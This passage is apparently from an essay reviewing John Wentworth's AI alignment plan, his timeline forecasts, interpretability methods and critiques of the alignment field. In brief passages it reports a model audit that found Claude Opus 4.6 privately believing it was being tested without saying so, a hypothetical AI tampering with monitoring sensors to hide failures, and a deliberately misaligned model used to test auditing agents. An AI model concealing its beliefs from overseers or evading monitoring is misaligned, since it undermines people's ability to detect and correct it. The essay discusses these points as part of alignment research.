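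*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. The tool starts as two copies of a language model. The first takes an activation, a list of numbers that records part of the model's internal state, and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original state. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they became more informative as it progressed in all three models studied. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

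"Approximately-useless" was therefore too strong. Wentworth's 2023 version of the objection is more defensible. He allowed that plain language might be the right format, but said someone would then have to check that people understand the words the same way the network does. Accurate reconstruction does not show this, because the writer and the reader are copies of the same model and may share associations that people lack.

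*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It describes a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparent responses. The paper points to similar results in AI, where several common methods produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, which the extra checks in the Claude audit partly do. Retargeting an AI's search would require much more, because a reading that is only usually right is not a safe basis for writing in a goal, though it can help people catch bad behaviour.

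Researchers also still disagree about what the basic parts of a network are. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence and that neurons are the right units. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

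If Cammarata is right, Wentworth was correct that networks are not hopelessly messy, but wrong to treat the neuron as a unit people chose because it was easy to measure. Either way, the field is still arguing about its basic unit, so it does not have the shared tools he forecast. He and Lorell also do not yet have a workable paradigm of their own.

### The two guesses about reasoning models

Wentworth made his latest timeline forecast in December 2024, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained, like its predecessor o1, to reason at length before answering. He thought everything depended on whether such models would reach criticality, his word for the point at which AI can autonomously improve itself in more than narrow ways. His median guess was that they would not, perhaps not even with the next generation of underlying model, but he was not very confident.

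Wentworth thought that if he was right, AGI probably needed one more advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. That advance would take about ten years, and he expected an AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, within the next year or so. If he was wrong, he thought criticality was two to three years away.

The first guess has not been proven wrong so far. AI does a great deal of the work at the leading companies, but people still direct it. As of November 2026, even forecasters who expected an intelligence explosion very soon predicted it for 2027. However, the two-to-three-year window has only just begun, since it runs from December 2026 to December 2027. The second guess was wrong, because no AI winter came in 2025 or 2026.

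The absence of a winter is also evidence about the first guess. Wentworth expected a winter only if reasoning models fell short, so its absence makes it more likely that they won't. He gave no exact figures, but suppose he had put a 60 per cent chance on their falling short, and a two-in-three chance on a winter if they did. Then there was a 20 per cent chance that they would fall short without a winter, and a 40 per cent chance that they would reach criticality. Seeing no winter would lower the chance that they fall short from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent.

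This calculation assumes there are only two possibilities. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested a third, in which progress continues steadily and criticality is about five years off, and asked how Wentworth's timelines had changed. Wentworth had not published a 2026 update by early December, but his recent updates have all come at the very end of that month.

### When should the strategy change?

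Since 2021 Wentworth has said he would change strategy substantially only if AGI were 18 to 24 months away. He expects assembling the best available solution would take less than a year, and the rest would allow for delays and a few rounds of improvement. Until then, he thinks even partial progress on abstraction is worth more than anything else he could do. In 2021 he said that if he learned AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months on his algorithms and then mainly apply them to interpretability.

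The rule is hard to follow because nobody knows when AGI is two years away. On Wentworth's faster 2024 timeline, criticality would arrive between December 2026 and December 2027. Counting back 18 to 24 months, the time to change strategy fell between December 2024 and June 2026. On the slower timeline, that time is still years away. To apply the rule, Wentworth needs a probability for each timeline and a threshold for how likely the faster one must be before he acts on it. He published neither. In December 2025 he and Lorell wrote that they mostly planned to stay with foundational work "until very late in the game". That makes sense if the slower timeline is much more likely, but it is a large risk if the two are about equally likely.

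The estimate of under a year also looks optimistic. Wentworth and Lorell made a similar rush on a smaller scale with the image editor, when they tried the quickest route from their existing theory to something that worked. After three to four months they had no product and little idea of what to fix. An attempt to align an AGI would start from a better theory, but the task would be far harder and failure could be fatal.

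### Can people hand alignment research to AI?

Wentworth accepts that if time is short, AI will have to do much of the alignment research. But he thinks people will get useful work from it only to the extent that they understand alignment themselves. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client takes that to mean it is possible in principle. A better expert would help a little, but a client who understood lines would help much more. Wentworth and Lorell add that people need enough understanding to tell real progress from "slop", work that only looks good.

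AI's recent successes in mathematics are a useful test of this argument. The LessWrong post *anaguma's Shortform* relates an autumn 2026 account by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him that an internal model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is correct, the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on the same problem with help from AI, and had released proofs of related results that the program Lean had checked line by line.

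Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly long before AI began to work on it. When a problem is stated exactly and a program can check the answer, the client does not have to understand how the expert solved it. Wentworth's argument is therefore wrong for this kind of work, which now includes some very hard problems. It still applies where people can't say exactly what they want or recognise it when they get it, which is currently true of much of alignment.

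Software shows a similar pattern. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it predicted a limit closer to hours or days of human work.

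Some alignment research can also be checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents that could use the text-translation tool did better than those without it. The researchers could score the agents because they had planted the fault themselves. When a model develops a fault on its own, researchers have no known answer to compare with the agents' findings.

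Some parts of Wentworth's own programme are easier to check than others. Once someone states a conjecture about natural latents precisely, an AI could prove or refute it, and an AI would probably have caught the faulty proof behind his 2022 update. Using AI for such proofs could give him and Lorell some of the extra productivity they need. But someone has to choose the right definitions first, and that choice is much harder to check.

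## Does a plan like this help or mislead?

Wentworth treats The Plan as a prediction of the path he thinks most likely, given his own efforts, rather than as a list of steps to carry out. He explained why in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, an essay from October 2022. A school pupil who wants to become a doctor can treat a plan as a series of targets, because many people have taken the same route and the steps are well known. Nobody has solved alignment before, so Wentworth expects surprises along the way.

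Wentworth chooses his daily work by looking for robust bottlenecks, subproblems that block many routes to the goal. If the route he expects turns out to be wrong, a solution to one of these subproblems will probably still be useful on the right route.

His example is someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, the device we now call a transistor. The existing theories don't work, the first designs have failed, and nobody can tell which assumption is wrong. Wentworth would make sure he could build prototypes quickly, including from odd materials, and look for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Whenever a prototype behaved strangely, he would work out which conditions he had to control to reproduce the behavior. He thinks this might have led him to the two missing insights, that the device needed very pure silicon with traces of other elements added and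 that the surfaces where different materials meet were important.

Wentworth already knew the outcome when he chose this example. One commenter liked the idea but found it vague and asked for more cases. The work he describes is also nearly all experimental, whereas he and Lorell spend most of their time on theory. Their equivalent of seeing the fields inside a prototype would be the "thermometer of abstraction", which they have not built. So the example supports looking for bottlenecks more than it supports their way of doing so.

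### Could anything have changed the research?

Wentworth's own case is a partial test of the idea. When he stopped aiming directly at human values in 2022, his research hardly changed. His interest shifted slightly from what form values take in general to which designs and algorithms would pursue them. He saw this as a success because the work still made sense after a real surprise.

A sceptic could say that no surprise would have redirected Wentworth. The change of target was a mild test, because whatever the target, someone has to express it in the AI's concepts. A surprise would threaten the research only if it showed that people can align an AI without a theory of abstraction. For example, a company might train an AI to pursue a chosen goal and find that it kept doing so in situations very unlike its training, even though nobody had a theory of its concepts. But that evidence would come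 late, and Wentworth doubts that people could recognise it.

An earlier sign would be whether researchers taking other approaches need the theory. If a team working on corrigibility got past an obstacle by using natural latents, that would be good evidence that the bottleneck is robust. If nobody but Wentworth and Lorell has found a use for them after several more years, the sceptic is probably right.

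Wentworth proposed a similar check in the 2022 essay. If a bottleneck is robust, more people should arrive at it as they make progress on different agendas. He pointed out that Christiano and Garrabrant had. The wider field did not arrive at it, and by the end of 2024 he had explained this in a way that did not count against his choice.

### "Streetlighting"

Wentworth gave this explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), which he called a postmortem. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

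Part of the explanation is selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Because progress is much easier to measure than the effect on humanity's survival, the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth thinks selection also affects companies, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI will adopt whichever theory of alignment is easiest to reconcile with racing.

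He also thinks researchers flinch from hard problems. Carol works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that some failures would leave no trace. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She comes up with reasons afterwards, perhaps that near-term AIs will solve the harder problem.

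Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see right away how to approach the hard problems. He blames the present situation mainly on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, and would like the physicists to form a mostly separate community.

In the post, Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and he refers readers to other posts for the argument. In one of them, Soares says that current proposals neglect the danger that an AI's abilities may suddenly generalise much further than its alignment does.

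The selection argument gives a good reason not to judge a research topic by its popularity. But Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones. A LessWrong reviewer who scored the post −4 argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since people should take into account where they can make progress. This reply is strong because Alice's months of work also brought nobody closer to a solution. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is predictably poor and a few people do good work anyway. If so, a lot of weak research doesn't show that alignment is in unusual trouble.

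The flinching argument is weaker. Wentworth says that people who flinch will always find a rationalisation, so it is hard to tell them apart from people who have considered and rejected his view. Another reviewer dismissed this as "armchair psychologizing". Wentworth had apologised in advance to the researchers concerned and admitted he was being unfair to them.

The field may also have gone elsewhere for simpler reasons. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all work on agent foundations was doomed. Another commenter suggested that physicists make progress because they can use experiments to find their mistakes, and that alignment theory mostly lacks such experiments. This commenter was sometimes half-tempted to call the theorists the real streetlighters, since they prove things about toy models that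 leave out the difficult details.

A third reviewer found the post insightful and gave it +4, but disliked the assumption that researchers must start from the final problem and work backwards, arguing that people with good research taste can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. This objection applies to plans in general, and Wentworth's history gives it some support, since he was puzzling over bacteria and markets before he looked at AI.

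If selection and flinching determine what researchers work on, agreement among them is also weaker evidence than Wentworth took it to be in 2022. He can still say that Christiano and Garrabrant reached the problem from different directions. But he cannot treat agreement as evidence for his view while attributing all disagreement to other people's failings.

### What readers get from the posts

LessWrong members score older posts in an annual review, and those who reviewed the series mostly liked it. One gave *The Plan* +9 because it left them feeling they could pursue the plan themselves and make some progress, which they called "a shockingly high bar" for an alignment plan. Another gave *The Plan − 2022 Update* +4, saying the field badly needed people who worked full-time on an approach they were optimistic about and wrote annual reflections on it. A reviewer of the 2023 post said it had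 helped them find a foothold in agent foundations, and wished everyone doing important work would publish something similar. Soares was unimpressed by Wentworth's mathematics but credited him with having a vision for solving the whole problem.

This praise is for the clarity and ambition of the posts, and is hardly evidence that the plan will work. But clarity helps critics too. Because Wentworth wrote down how a theorem about shared concepts is supposed to lead to an aligned AI, Shah could object to one particular step, the assumption that an AI has a general search process. Wentworth's published forecasts also let critics judge whether he is behind schedule, and he has described his failed projects in some detail.

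The plan may be harder for newcomers to take up than it looks. Wentworth spent part of 2022 training researchers, and in 2024 he concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study. Someone who read the 2021 post and felt able to pursue the plan could easily end up like Alice.

Early confidence is a more serious worry. Wentworth gave better than even odds in 2021, before he had much to show, and other people repeated them. In January 2023, the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy advertised its interview, *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), by saying he thought people could align AI in 10 to 15 years, with "greater than 50/50 probability". When LessWrong featured the 2022 update, the person who chose it called it one of the most hopeful things they had read recently, mainly because alignment seemed to be acquiring a paradigm. They added that they were not an alignment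 researcher and did not put much weight on their own assessment. The paradigm did not arrive, and Wentworth lowered his odds in public, but someone who had heard the podcast would have needed to come back almost two years later to find out.

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought progress looked slow compared with how close Wentworth and Lorell seemed to think they were. The commenter was referring to their 2024 estimate of how much more productive they needed to be. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that they were admitting they were behind. Even so, the estimate implies that two people were already working at a quarter to a third of the pace needed to solve alignment in about ten years, which is a remarkable claim.

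A second commenter agreed, guessing that about 10,000 people in history had added at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts, but thought he was very likely among the ten people who had publicly shown the best understanding of alignment. Another commenter ranked his writing on the philosophy of alignment third, behind Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, but ranked his research lower. These readers thought more highly of Wentworth's judgement about the problem than of his progress on it.

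A researcher can explain where their work might lead without giving such high odds. Steven Byrnes studies how to align AI that learns in roughly the way the brain does, and says he has no technical plan he has strong reason to trust. The least bad plan he knows is to wait until an AI has learned the concept of human flourishing, then edit its internals so it values that concept very highly. This is similar to retargeting the search.

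Byrnes lists ways this plan could go wrong. People might pick out the AI's concept of someone saying "human flourishing" and mistake it for the concept of human flourishing itself, or the concept might break down as the AI learned more. He says he doesn't know whether the result would be good. Most of his research is on how human social instincts work, which could improve the plan or lead to a different one. His readers can see how this research is meant to matter, and they have little reason to think that somebody has the problem under control.

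### Who would use the result?

The Plan doesn't specify the steps after retargeting. A reader of the 2022 update asked Wentworth whether he still meant to train an aligned AGI unilaterally. He answered that people often make plans for a "we" that will never follow them. A real plan, he said, relies only on what the planner can do alone and what everyone else would predictably do anyway. He could write a paper hoping to interest specialists in complex systems, but he couldn't make a large AI company well run. He expected the companies to drift with prevailing opinion, so if the field settled on decoding the internal language of neural networks, there was a strong chance they would do a lot of useful work on it.

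When someone asked a similar question about the 2023 post, Wentworth answered that if the research went unexpectedly well, he and Lorell would sell a product that controlled an AI model by changing its internals, which would work much better than writing prompts. The big companies would then try to copy the product or buy them out, so he and Lorell wouldn't need to persuade anybody.

Neither answer depends on companies being wise or generous, which is a strength. But the field did not settle on decoding networks, and the image editor, their first attempt at a product of this kind, did not work. Even commercial success would not show whether the steering still worked on a system more capable than people, because customers would be paying for a model that is easier to steer in everyday use. The answers also don't cover what should happen if one company adopts the method and a rival does not,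 or what governments should do.

A theorist can reasonably leave those questions to others, but the odds Wentworth gave in 2021 were for the whole plan, including the blank step.

Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares (2022), all then at MIRI, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for alignment. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach, which was roughly to use imperfectly aligned AI to help align AI, although they disagreed with it. They did not expect events to follow any plan exactly, but they thought writing one makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and work out what else must change when an assumption fails. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan. A commenter thought it more likely that the companies had done plenty of strategic thinking without agreeing on a view or writing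 it down.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a plan for governments, written by Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people. These AIs then work on alignment inside secure data centres. Around 2040, if everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, they are given the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

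The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave as usual. By Wentworth's standard, this is a plan for a "we" that may never follow it. Alexander defends it as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or weakening safety rules, voters can ask where that leads and whether it is as good as Plan A. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

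Plan A is most detailed where Wentworth's plan is blank. It relies on AIs to do most of the alignment research, up to tens of billions of researcher-years. If Wentworth is right that people's understanding limits how much AI can help, Plan A also needs some of the understanding he is trying to develop.

Readers can judge Wentworth by his forecasts and by his own rule about when to change strategy, but they cannot hold him responsible for what the companies do. They can expect more of a company, because it controls its own training and releases and can follow its plan or explain why it changed it. Plan A describes choices that governments have not made, so it would make little sense to judge it as a forecast. Its critics can ask whether inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of the chips, and whether China would have good enough reasons to sign.
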